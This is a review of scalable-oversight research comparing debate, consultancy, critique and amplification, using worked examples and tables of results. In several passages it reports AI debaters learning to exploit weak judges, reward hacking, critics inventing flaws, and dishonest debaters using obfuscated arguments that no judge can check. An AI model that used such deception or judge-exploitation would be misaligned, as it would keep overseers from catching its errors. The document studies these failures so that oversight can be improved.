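Model judges gave inconsistent results. When the researchers did not try to induce any prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. The 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports more favourable results. Debate beat consultancy for all five types of judge, and model judges with human personas reached 78.5% after debates in which the debaters knew the personas. The two sets of results are compatible, because a judge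 can do better after a debate than after a consultancy and still do worse than before hearing either. Debate may work only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, a condition that Carro and colleagues cite from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

All of these experiments prompted models to argue rather than training them on the judge's verdicts, although training is the main intended use of debate. There is less evidence from training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a 2024 experiment in which training models to win debates against themselves improved judge accuracy by about 4%. Carro and colleagues cite two experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate produced less reward hacking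 (earning reward by exploiting faults in the scoring) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

### Letting the experts concede

A debater has to defend its side to the end. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, the researchers asked whether the judge would do better if the experts could change their minds. Their protocol, disagreement resolution, works as follows:

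1. Two expert models answer a question independently and give their arguments.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the particular premise or step on which they differ.
3. Each updates its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

The test used 620 multiple-choice questions, at graduate level or harder, on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, which saw the full question in every condition. The researchers also tried double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case from each expert but neither expert sees the other's arguments.

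On average, judges scored 19.6% alone, 49.2% with debate, 57.0% with double consultancy and 62.1% with disagreement resolution. Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of dataset, judge and expert pair, and the gap was statistically significant in eight of those ten.

Comparing these averages with the lone judge's score overstates how much each protocol helps. One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who picked between their answers at random would score 50%. Debate scored about the same. It also did worse than double consultancy in eight of the twelve combinations, so letting the experts attack each other's arguments often seems to have made the judge's task harder. Disagreement resolution is the only interactive protocol that the results show to be generally better than double consultancy, although the paper makes this claim about interactive protocols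 as a group.

The even simpler method of always trusting the stronger expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution, but results varied by pair. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution scored 56.5%, well below Claude's 64.4% alone. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, discussion improved the score to 67.6%, from Kimi's 64.9% alone.

As the paper's theory predicts, the judge contributed very little to these scores. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how well two models can settle a disagreement between themselves. In a further test with stronger judges, debate scored about three points higher, whereas the weakest judges did about six points better with disagreement resolution. The judge's ability can therefore change which protocol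 scores higher, even when the experts stay the same.

### Small changes to open consultancy

Recchia and colleagues also used always trusting the expert as the standard in their study of confirmation bias. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot whose first answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers.

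Participants who read both arguments were 73% accurate, and those who did not were 69% accurate. The difference was not significant, and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's first answer. Encouragingly, when the chatbot was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were right more often than those who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating, but it resembles what Kenton and colleagues found when model judges received an opponent's arguments.

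Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly even though the chatbot's first answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. They warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that could deceive competently.

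Their second experiment gave people more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received six prioritized research questions from GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Those with the research questions scored 73%, and those without scored 74%.

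This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing task decomposition, though Recchia and colleagues do not present it that way, and participants had no fixed procedure for answering the subquestions and combining the results. It still shows one way decomposition might fail. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought at least one of its research questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction, but often that fewer than half would. People in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

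### Critique against a majority vote

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* reports the main comparison involving critique, which it tests against voting. The researchers gave 32 graduates five sets of 64 exam questions. Some participants answered directly. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. A third group read two answers and two critiques before answering.

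On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for direct answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques. But each critique of a critique required the work of five people. A majority vote among five direct answers scored 81.8%, and a vote among critiques that took the same effort scored 86.6%. Critiques of critiques still scored about four points higher than the better vote on mathematics, but on the other four exams their lead was at most one question. Most of the apparent gain from criticism could therefore have come from asking more people.

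The researchers then had people assess a model's work on harder mathematics problems. People scored 43.8% alone, 68.8% after reading two answers by the model Qwen2.5-72B, and 70.3% after also reading its critiques. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered the score to 65.6%. The model's own answers were right 63.3% of the time, so people with its help did better than they would have by just accepting its answers. But most of their improvement came from seeing the answers, and the critiques helped them get only one more question right out of 64.

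### The results side by side

| Study | Protocols compared | What the judge could see | Measure | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Debate, consultancy | Quotations from a hidden story | Accuracy of human judges | Debate, 84% to 74%; no difference with GPT-4 as debater |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate, consultancy, judge alone | Quotations from a hidden story | Accuracy of human and model judges | Debate, for both kinds of judge |
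| Kenton and colleagues, reading tasks | Debate, consultancy, judge alone | Quotations, or the whole article | Accuracy of model judges | Judge alone with the article, then debate |
| Kenton and colleagues, other tasks | Debate, consultancy, judge alone | The full question | Accuracy of model judges | Debate over consultancy; little between debate and judge alone |
| *Recursive Self-Critiquing* | Critique, critique of critique, majority vote | The question and earlier answers | Accuracy of human judges | Critique of critique, narrowly on most exams |
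| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Chat with a model, with or without arguments for both answers | The question and the model's replies | Accuracy of human judges | No significant difference; neither beat deference |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | A model's answer, with or without research questions | The question, the answer and the internet | Accuracy of human judges | No significant difference |
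| *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* | Disagreement resolution, debate, double consultancy, judge alone | The full question | Accuracy of model judges where two experts disagree | Disagreement resolution, 62.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, consultancy | Two rival claims, with no source text | Accuracy before and after | Debate for people; mixed for models |

The ranking of oversight methods changes with what the judge can see. When Khan and colleagues hid the story from judges, debate raised the scores of both human and model judges 28 points above their unaided scores. Most of that advantage disappeared when Kenton and colleagues hid nothing, so the 28-point gain is a poor guide to how much debate would help a reviewer who already has all the evidence. Debate beat consultancy in most of these studies, but the consultant usually had to defend an assigned answer that was wrong half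 the time. In the one study in the table where the judge read two independent cases, debate came second to that method.

The table also doesn't show how critique, decomposition and debate rank, because no study in it tests all three. Critique is compared with voting, and decomposition appears only as a list of research questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest iterated amplification for future work. No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 scores decomposition and debate on the same questions. One likely reason is the choice of tasks. A multiple-choice question suits debate because it comes with two sides, but it has little to split up. Decomposition should matter most for tasks like judging a 120-page report, which none of these studies included.

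### Choosing before the evidence is complete

*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, considers how to oversee AI agents, which carry out many steps with little supervision. It discusses debate, recursive reward modelling (which trains models to help evaluate other models' work) and process reward models (which score each step of a solution), and concludes that it is premature to rank the three for agents in real use. Process reward models have good results in mathematics, where someone can check each step, but open-ended work often has no steps that can be checked this way. The studies in the table support this caution because in all of them a judge picks an answer to a question, and none follows an agent through a long task.

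A developer with a fixed budget must still choose. If it declines to rank the methods, it will probably keep whatever procedure is already in place, such as a reviewer working alone. It could run its own trial, but it would learn little from a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Michael and colleagues found, between 84% and 74%, the health ministry would need about 250 verdicts under each protocol. At an hour per verdict, that is 500 hours of reviewing.

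The ministry would therefore have to rely on evidence from the published study whose judge was most like its own. Its civil servant can open the records, so she is closer to the judges who could read the article than to those who saw only selected quotations. The ministry should first spend its budget on giving her more time with the records. A debate becomes worth paying for if she can follow the arguments but still cannot tell which side is right with the records in front of her.

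## Critique as a component of debate

If the ministry pays for a debate, the civil servant will first read one model's objection to the screening report. A critic working alone could write the same objection for less money, so the later speeches, in which each side answers the other, are worth paying for only if they lead her to a better verdict than the objection alone would. Researchers can test this by stopping debates after the opening critique and checking whether the judge's verdicts change.

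### Useful critics that invent flaws

In a 2022 OpenAI experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each assisted reader saw eight model-written critiques of a summary. The critiques helped even when people had written the summary to mislead, with assisted readers finding the intended flaw 50% more often than unassisted readers. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but on most tasks they were also better at criticising their own answers.

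*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to review computer code. The researchers paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in model-written code, record each bug, and rank several critiques of the altered program. Because the programmers knew what was wrong, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers then trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique that ranked highly.

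CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques tended to list more real bugs and more invented ones. Reviewers who edited a draft by CriticGPT, often by deleting comments, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

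An invented flaw wastes ten minutes of the civil servant's time if she can check it against the records, but it may lead her to reject a sound report if she can't. In a debate, the other side can reply that the flaw isn't real, which is a good reason to expect a critique with rebuttals to work better than a critique alone.

### A debate built around a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tests that expectation. Its protocol works as follows:

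1. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer to a problem.
2. A copy of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and decides whether to agree or disagree with it.
3. The proposer and the critic argue for their positions in two rounds of speeches.
4. A weaker model, the judge, reads the exchange and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

Both participants can win this debate, unlike the zero-sum debate that Irving and colleagues proposed. If the answer is right and the critic agrees with it, both win. If the critic objects to an answer the judge accepts, the critic loses. The critic therefore has no reason to object to everything.

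The researchers used 976 programming problems from the CodeContests+ dataset and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests. In the puzzles, a solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce a new grid with every cell correct. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole answer, so the critic could not help merely by passing on information the judge lacked. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer and there is no critic.

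The table gives results for five pairs of models. The gain is in macro-F1 points, which give correct and incorrect answers equal weight. The "own checks" columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some checking of its own. The last column shows how often the judge gave the same verdict when it read only the answer and the opening critique.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Own checks, consultancy | Own checks, debate | Same verdict without rebuttals |
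|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 86.6% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. The size of the gain on the puzzles is uncertain because there were only 120 of them. For the Opus pair, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 26 points. The results for the other two judges are compatible with no effect or a gain of a few points.

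Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted an answer in 18.3% of all cases after a consultancy and in 8.3% after a debate. For Opus 4.5 the share fell from 27.7% to 18.5%, and for Qwen3.5-35B from 16.0% to 8.7%. Wrong rejections did not become more common, so the critics rarely persuaded these judges to reject a correct answer.

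*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's plainer account of the same experiments, describes a typical success. The task was to build a tree of *n* connected points in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program declared the task impossible if *s* was less than *n*, but the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases from the problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge could check that one claim without solving the problem. It tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that no such tree can have a sum below 5, and rejected the program.

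### More text or a second look

The researchers added a second consultant to test whether a debate's extra text and computation explained the gain. Two copies of the strong model each wrote and defended an answer without seeing the other's work, and the judge assessed both answers. On the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, a difference that could be due to chance. On the smaller Qwen pair, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638.

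The evidence from this control is limited to one pair of models on one kind of task, because debate had not helped the smaller pair in the first place and the researchers did not repeat the control on the puzzles. The second consultant also defended its own answer and never examined the first consultant's. The control shows that more advocacy didn't help the judge, but it doesn't compare a critic with other uses of the same computation, such as letting several judges vote.

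The result also seems to conflict with the experiments on disagreement resolution, where a judge who read two independent cases usually did better than one who read a debate. The conflict may come from the different kinds of questions. In those experiments the two experts always disagreed at first, so the judge could tell from the second case that something was in dispute. But two programs for the same problem can look entirely different and both be correct, in which case the judge learns little about the first by reading the second.

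### What the rebuttals added

To measure the value of the later speeches, the researchers had the judge read only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and the differences in macro-F1 were too small to distinguish from chance. With the Gemini pair, the rebuttals changed one verdict out of 120.

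The researchers tested the larger Qwen pair most thoroughly, also trying a stronger judge and a simpler prompt. They had originally prompted the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace an example through the code. All figures in this table are macro-F1 scores.

| Judge and prompt | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
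| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

In every row, the critique accounts for all of debate's advantage over the bare answer, and the later speeches never raised the score. Those speeches also roughly doubled the text the models processed, from about 31,000 to 60,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem on the larger Qwen pair. For the Opus pair, a full debate cost an estimated $1.55 per puzzle and a critique $0.76, not counting the cost of writing the answer. The critique also cost less than the consultancy, which came to $1.48.

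These results change how a comparison between critique and debate should be interpreted. A study might have one group of judges read an answer and an objection, and another group read the same two texts followed by rebuttals. The second protocol contains the first, so comparing their scores is an ablation that measures only what the rebuttals contributed. A tie would mean that the rebuttals were not worth the extra effort on those tasks, not that two independent methods were equally good. By the same reasoning, the paper's main result for debate is also a result for critique, since a single critique beats consultancy by about as much.

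Critique and debate would be real alternatives if their incentives differed. This experiment involved no training, but a developer might, for instance, train one critic to raise valid objections and another to win arguments. The two critics could then write different opening critiques, and removing the rebuttals from debate would not turn it into critique.

### When a critic helps the judge

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, but this ability does not predict when a critic will help. The five strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time, yet two of the five judges gained nothing from debate.

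According to the paper, critique helps only if two conditions hold. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the answer alone. The critic–judge gap is the difference between their macro-F1 scores. Second, the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the gap was about zero, and the judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate of checking fell from 82% after a consultancy to 31% after a debate, and to 16% when the judge read only the answer and the critique.

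In one example of a failure to check, gpt-oss-20B judged a proposer's program that printed 4 for the input *n* = 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to exactly this input. The judge then wrote a table of test cases in which the program handled *n* = 0 separately and printed 1, although the program contained no such step. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the critic–judge gap is stronger than the evidence for the checking condition. In all five pairs, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one fails. The checking rates also come from Claude Opus, which reviewed the transcripts using a fixed questionnaire, and the researchers had not yet compared its ratings with a person's. A drop from 82% to 16% is probably too large to be caused by errors in Claude's ratings, but the exact percentages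 are less certain.

A judge could benefit from a better critic by copying its opinion without checking anything. In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own. For Gemini, the critic's opinion was wrong in 9% of cases and the judge's verdict after the debate was wrong in 8%. The figures were 22% and 19% for Opus, and 11% and 12% for the larger Qwen pair. A developer who used the critic's opinion as the label, without a judge, would have done about as well.

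The judge becomes more important if the critic may be trying to mislead. In this experiment, the prompts encouraged the critic to be right, so a judge who deferred to it lost little. A judge who deferred to a dishonest critic would have no protection. The judge's checking may therefore matter more for safety than its effect on these scores suggests.

The gap also explains why a better judge gained less from debate. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B raised the score for the answer alone, but the score with a critique stayed at about 0.85, so the critique added less. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, or to 1.9 with the simpler prompt, which could be chance.

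Elasky and colleagues say that debate helped when the weak judge was above a capability threshold. Taken together, the results suggest that the judge has to be good enough to check an objection but not so good that it would have found the flaw itself. A judge's ability to solve the problems alone is a poor guide to whether debate will help it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

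### Auditing a critic before using it

The researchers turn these conditions into an audit for developers to run before using debate. The developer collects a small set of cases with known answers, compares the critic with the unaided judge, and then reads some short debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

Suppose the ministry has 60 old reports, 30 sound and 30 flawed, and a statistician has already found the errors. Without help, the civil servant accepts 27 of the sound reports and 18 of the flawed ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.63. The critic endorses 26 of the sound reports and 8 of the flawed ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.80. The critic–judge gap is 0.17, so the critic passes the first part of the audit. The ministry would then show the civil servant some of the critic's objections and see whether she opens the records. If she only repeats the objections in her own words,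 the ministry should change her instructions before it pays for more speeches.

The audit has to use the same judge and the same instructions as the real system. For the larger Qwen pair, switching only the prompt to a simpler one raised the judge's unaided score from 0.661 to 0.746, which removed almost half of the gap. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's score after a debate from 0.787 to 0.732.

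The critic's two kinds of mistake should also be counted separately. Across the five pairs, critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of cases. They objected to a correct answer in less than 2% of the puzzles but in 3% to 11% of the programming problems. The researchers suggest that a made-up rule is hard to defend when there are several worked examples to check it against, while a made-up account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge who isn't running it. In one such case, the critic left out a step that reduced a counter and concluded that a correct program would fail. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated its original account. The civil servant would face the same difficulty if she had no records to check an objection against.

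### How far the result reaches

The experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* doesn't establish that rebuttals are useless. It covered only five pairs of models, and the paper presents the critic–judge gap as a hypothesis. The paper also warns that its findings don't transfer cleanly to debates where each side has to defend an assigned answer.

The tasks also favoured a single critique. One failing input proves a program wrong, and one contradictory cell can do the same for a puzzle. In Irving and colleagues' terms, these problems have the form "is there an answer that survives every objection?", and a judge needs only one objection if they can check it. Under their theory, further turns should matter on harder problems, where the judge can't tell whether the objection is sound without hearing the reply. If the mortality table really covered a different age group from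 the ministry's records, a critique alone would lead the civil servant to reject a sound report, because she would need the proposer's reply to learn why the figures differed.

In the earlier debates about hidden stories, judges of human debaters sometimes made mistakes because they stopped too early. But extra rounds did not help when language models debated, so current models may make poor use of them.

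The researchers chose code and puzzles because they could verify the answers, and they excluded tasks with less reliable answer keys. In pilot debates on mathematics, models often reached the right number through faulty reasoning, so a critic could correctly attack the reasoning and still get the label wrong. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, judges accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% without a debate. The researchers attribute this mostly to faulty tests and unclear instructions, and their review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One test expected nine dates for a ten-day period that included both end dates. Research plans and policy reports have no answer key, so it remains unknown whether a critic's opening would be enough for them.

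Finally, the experiment measured verdicts but didn't use them for training. Elasky and colleagues describe two interpretations of what the result means for training. A pessimist would say that rebuttals add nothing useful and that developers should train critics to write one good critique. An optimist would say that current debaters haven't learned to use the later rounds, and that training could teach them.

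Rebuttals might also affect training even if they never change a verdict. A critic trained in full debates would learn that the proposer can expose invented bugs, and it might stop inventing them, which would improve its opening critique. Cutting rebuttals from the transcripts of untrained models cannot reveal this effect.

### Critiques of critiques

Another way to extend a critique is to have someone criticise it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* starts from the common view that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A critique also has to be produced, so the researchers reason that checking a critique should be easier than writing it, and suggest that the same should hold at the next level and the one after that. They compare this to a manager who reviews subordinates' assessments without going through all the details.

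As in the comparison with voting, a critic reads two answers and then gives its own answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques.

When people judged other people's work, second-level critiques clearly beat a vote of equal effort only on school mathematics. The researchers also added a third level on two of the five exams, and accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.2% in English and from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics. Each third-level critique required the work of seven people. The best votes that used the same effort scored 63.3% and 91.2%, so the third level beat them by about two or three questions out of 64 on each exam. In English, people took 14 minutes per question at the third level and 18 when they answered directly.

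The researchers then had people assess the work of two language models on harder questions. The table shows people's accuracy in percent, first alone and then as they read more of the model's output.

| Test and model | Model alone | People alone | With the model's answers | With its critiques too | With its critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
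| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People usually did better than the model output they had read, which the researchers take as evidence that people can oversee a model that outperforms them. But in all four rows, most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Overall, adding critiques produced six more correct answers out of 256, and adding critiques of critiques produced one fewer. These results don't support the idea that each further level makes the judge's task easier.

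Models did worse as critics than people did. When the researchers had models criticise their own answers, the critiques and higher-level critiques usually failed to improve on the first answers. Some models did better on difficult questions. On hard mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B went from 31.7% for its direct answers to 35.9% at the third level. However, the researchers had selected questions on which its direct answers scored below 70% in the same runs, so part of the rise may reflect bad luck in those first answers.

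Qwen2.5-14B's critiques added so little because the model could recognise agreement between responses but could barely tell a good response from a bad one. When both responses were right, its critique reached the right answer 98.4% of the time. When only one was right, it did so 55.5% of the time, little better than choosing between them at random. When both were wrong, it did so 1.1% of the time. A critic like this would be of little help to a judge, for the same reason that the critics in the two unsuccessful debate pairs did not help.

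The researchers compare their method's structure to debate because both search depth-first, following one line of argument until somebody can settle it. Task decomposition searches breadth-first because it must answer every subquestion before combining the answers. For the screening report, a depth-first method might pursue a single dispute about age groups through several levels and leave most of the forty tables unread. This saves the civil servant a great deal of time if the dispute concerns the mortality table. But if both critics object to a misprint in chapter two, a critique of their critiques will probably be about the misprint too.

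## Task decomposition as a component of debate

Suppose the ministry's question about screening splits into ten subquestions, each of those splits into ten more, and each of those into ten again. This produces 1,000 small questions that the civil servant can answer directly. At ten minutes each, answering all of them would take her about 167 hours. If two debaters choose which subquestion to follow at each level, they reach a single small question in three steps, and she needs only ten minutes to answer it. How much she can infer from that answer about the other 999 depends on how well the debaters choose.

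### Two ways to use the same tree

Iterated amplification covers the tree through training. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as imitating deeper and deeper trees, because each round of training adds a level. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(*M*) for a person answering a question with access to a model *M*. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains *M* to imitate Amp(*M*). With unlimited data and a perfect learner, the result would be HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), Christiano's term for an enormous tree of people consulting one another.

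Recursive debate follows one path instead. A debater answers the question and lists subclaims that support the answer. The opponent picks a subclaim it thinks is false, the first debater splits it into further subclaims, and they continue until they reach a subclaim the judge can settle. The PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues assumes an opponent with unlimited computing power, which would always pick a false subclaim if there was one.

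In an online discussion of the 2018 debate proposal, Irving wrote that it was "too early to really distinguish" amplification and debate in practice, but he expected debates to be shorter. In amplification, a person has to think of the subquestion that reveals a flaw, which may be hard, and can ask only a few at a time, whereas a debater can point to one flaw among very many branches. For example, if an amplification tree takes three steps to reach 1,000 leaves, a debate could place all of them directly under the main question and take one step. For a computation of size *n*, Irving compared debates of constant depth with amplification trees whose depth grows with log *n*.

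Amplification seemed less adversarial to him because the model only learns to copy answers and has no opponent to beat. But neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely on that difference. In the thread with Irving, Christiano said he expected to train amplification partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the two methods look even more alike. In that setup, the model gives two answers, and a person decides which is better by asking the model subquestions. The main remaining difference is that amplification rewards the model for each subanswer as if it were the answer to a main question, while debate rewards it for subanswers that support its side's case.

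Christiano thought debate's main advantage was in choosing which subquestions to train on. If a tree of subquestions has 1,000 leaves, one of which contains an error, training on 100 leaves at random has a 10% chance of finding it. A debater who knows where the error is can reach it in three steps. He wrote that this had been his main argument for debate in 2015. On this view, decomposition produces the tree and debate is a way to search it, so ranking them would mean little. The argument assumes, however, that the debater knows where the error is.

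### A debate between amplified models

Hubinger (2020), in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, proposed a training procedure that combines the two methods. The participants in his debate are copies of the amplified model Amp(*M*), so each speech comes from a person consulting *M*, although to save effort the person takes part only some of the time. One round of training works as follows:

1. The developer draws a question.
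2. The amplified model gives an argument, including what it thinks the answer is. The system records the argument and a trace of how the amplified model produced it, so that others can inspect the reasoning.
3. The amplified model says whether the latest argument is a sufficient answer. If it isn't, the other side gives the next argument.
4. When the debate stops, the amplified model says whether the odd-numbered or the even-numbered arguments were more helpful.
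5. The developer trains *M* on the result.

The last step combines three training signals. The winning side gets a reward and the losing side a penalty, as in ordinary debate. An imitation loss measures how far *M*'s own answers are from those of the amplified model, as in ordinary amplification. A further penalty applies if the amplified model judges that *M* might behave catastrophically.

A developer can recover imitative amplification by gradually reducing the weight on the debate reward to zero, or debate by reducing the weight on the imitation loss. The procedure is also amplification if the debate always stops after one argument, because there is no opponent, and it becomes more like debate as the exchange gets longer. Hubinger liked this because the procedure would use amplification when a single argument was good enough and debate when it wasn't. One commenter pointed out that a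 weak model might never produce an argument that satisfied the stopping rule.

Another commenter raised a more basic objection. The case for debate rests on its equilibrium, the point at which neither player can do better by changing strategy. Two models that train against each other in a zero-sum game should approach that point, so researchers can ask whether the equilibrium is honest without studying every stage of training. In Hubinger's version, a person stands between each model and the game, and that person isn't playing to win. The commenter gave the example of a model advising someone on rock-paper-scissors. The best strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but this player dislikes paper and plays rock instead a third of the times the model recommends paper. To get an even split, the model should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%.

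The debate reward and the imitation loss also conflict in this example, although each would be reasonable alone. With the best advice, the player makes each move a third of the time, so the imitation loss pushes the model to recommend each move a third of the time. The player would then choose rock 44% of the time and paper only 22%, and an opponent could exploit this by playing paper more often.

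In his reply under *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, Hubinger said he was not very worried if the debate equilibrium changed somewhat, because he mostly wanted the procedure to end up as amplification. He also expected Amp(*M*) and *M* to become nearly the same by the end of training, so the person would barely alter the model's arguments and the original equilibrium would return. This answer is reasonable for the end of successful training, but it doesn't cover the earlier period, when the person still changes what the model proposes. Hubinger offered the design without an experiment, so we don't know how much the conflict would matter in practice.

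### Flaws that neither debater can find

Experiments with people revealed the more serious problem with the combination. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes work in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. The researchers chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As dishonest debaters found ways to win, the researchers changed the rules. They made debaters state separate claims and argue about one at a time, to stop evasion. They also let the opponent question a stand-in for the debater who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, to stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant.

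Researchers studying debate found no fix for one tactic, which they called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can split a question into so many difficult steps that nobody can locate the false one, even though both debaters know it exists.

Prime numbers give a simple example. Let *N* be the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that *N* is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and *N* into ten ranges, and makes a subclaim for each range that it contains no factor of *N*. The opponent knows that at least one subclaim is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. The RSA encryption system relies on this being hard for large numbers. If the opponent guesses a range, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller ones and the opponent must guess again, so the debate will almost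 certainly end at a range that contains no factor.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why finding factors is so much harder than running the test. They were more worried about their physics debates, in which dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. In their general recipe for building such arguments, the debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of these statements the same way.

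A version in formal logic shows why the recipe works. Suppose *F* is false and the debater wants to defend it. The debater picks a statement *A* with an even chance of being true, and claims both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. The debater then defends each claim with a new uncertain statement. To defend *A*, for example, the debater picks *B* and claims "*B* implies *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A*". Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, so any particular claim has less than a 0.1% chance of being false.

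An honest argument can look the same to a judge as a dishonest one with a hidden error. It may also be long, and one error might overturn its conclusion, so the dishonest debater can say that it probably contains a mistake nobody can find. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound, the other says it contains a hidden error, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct. In one honest argument the researchers laid out, the widest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers considered unreasonable.

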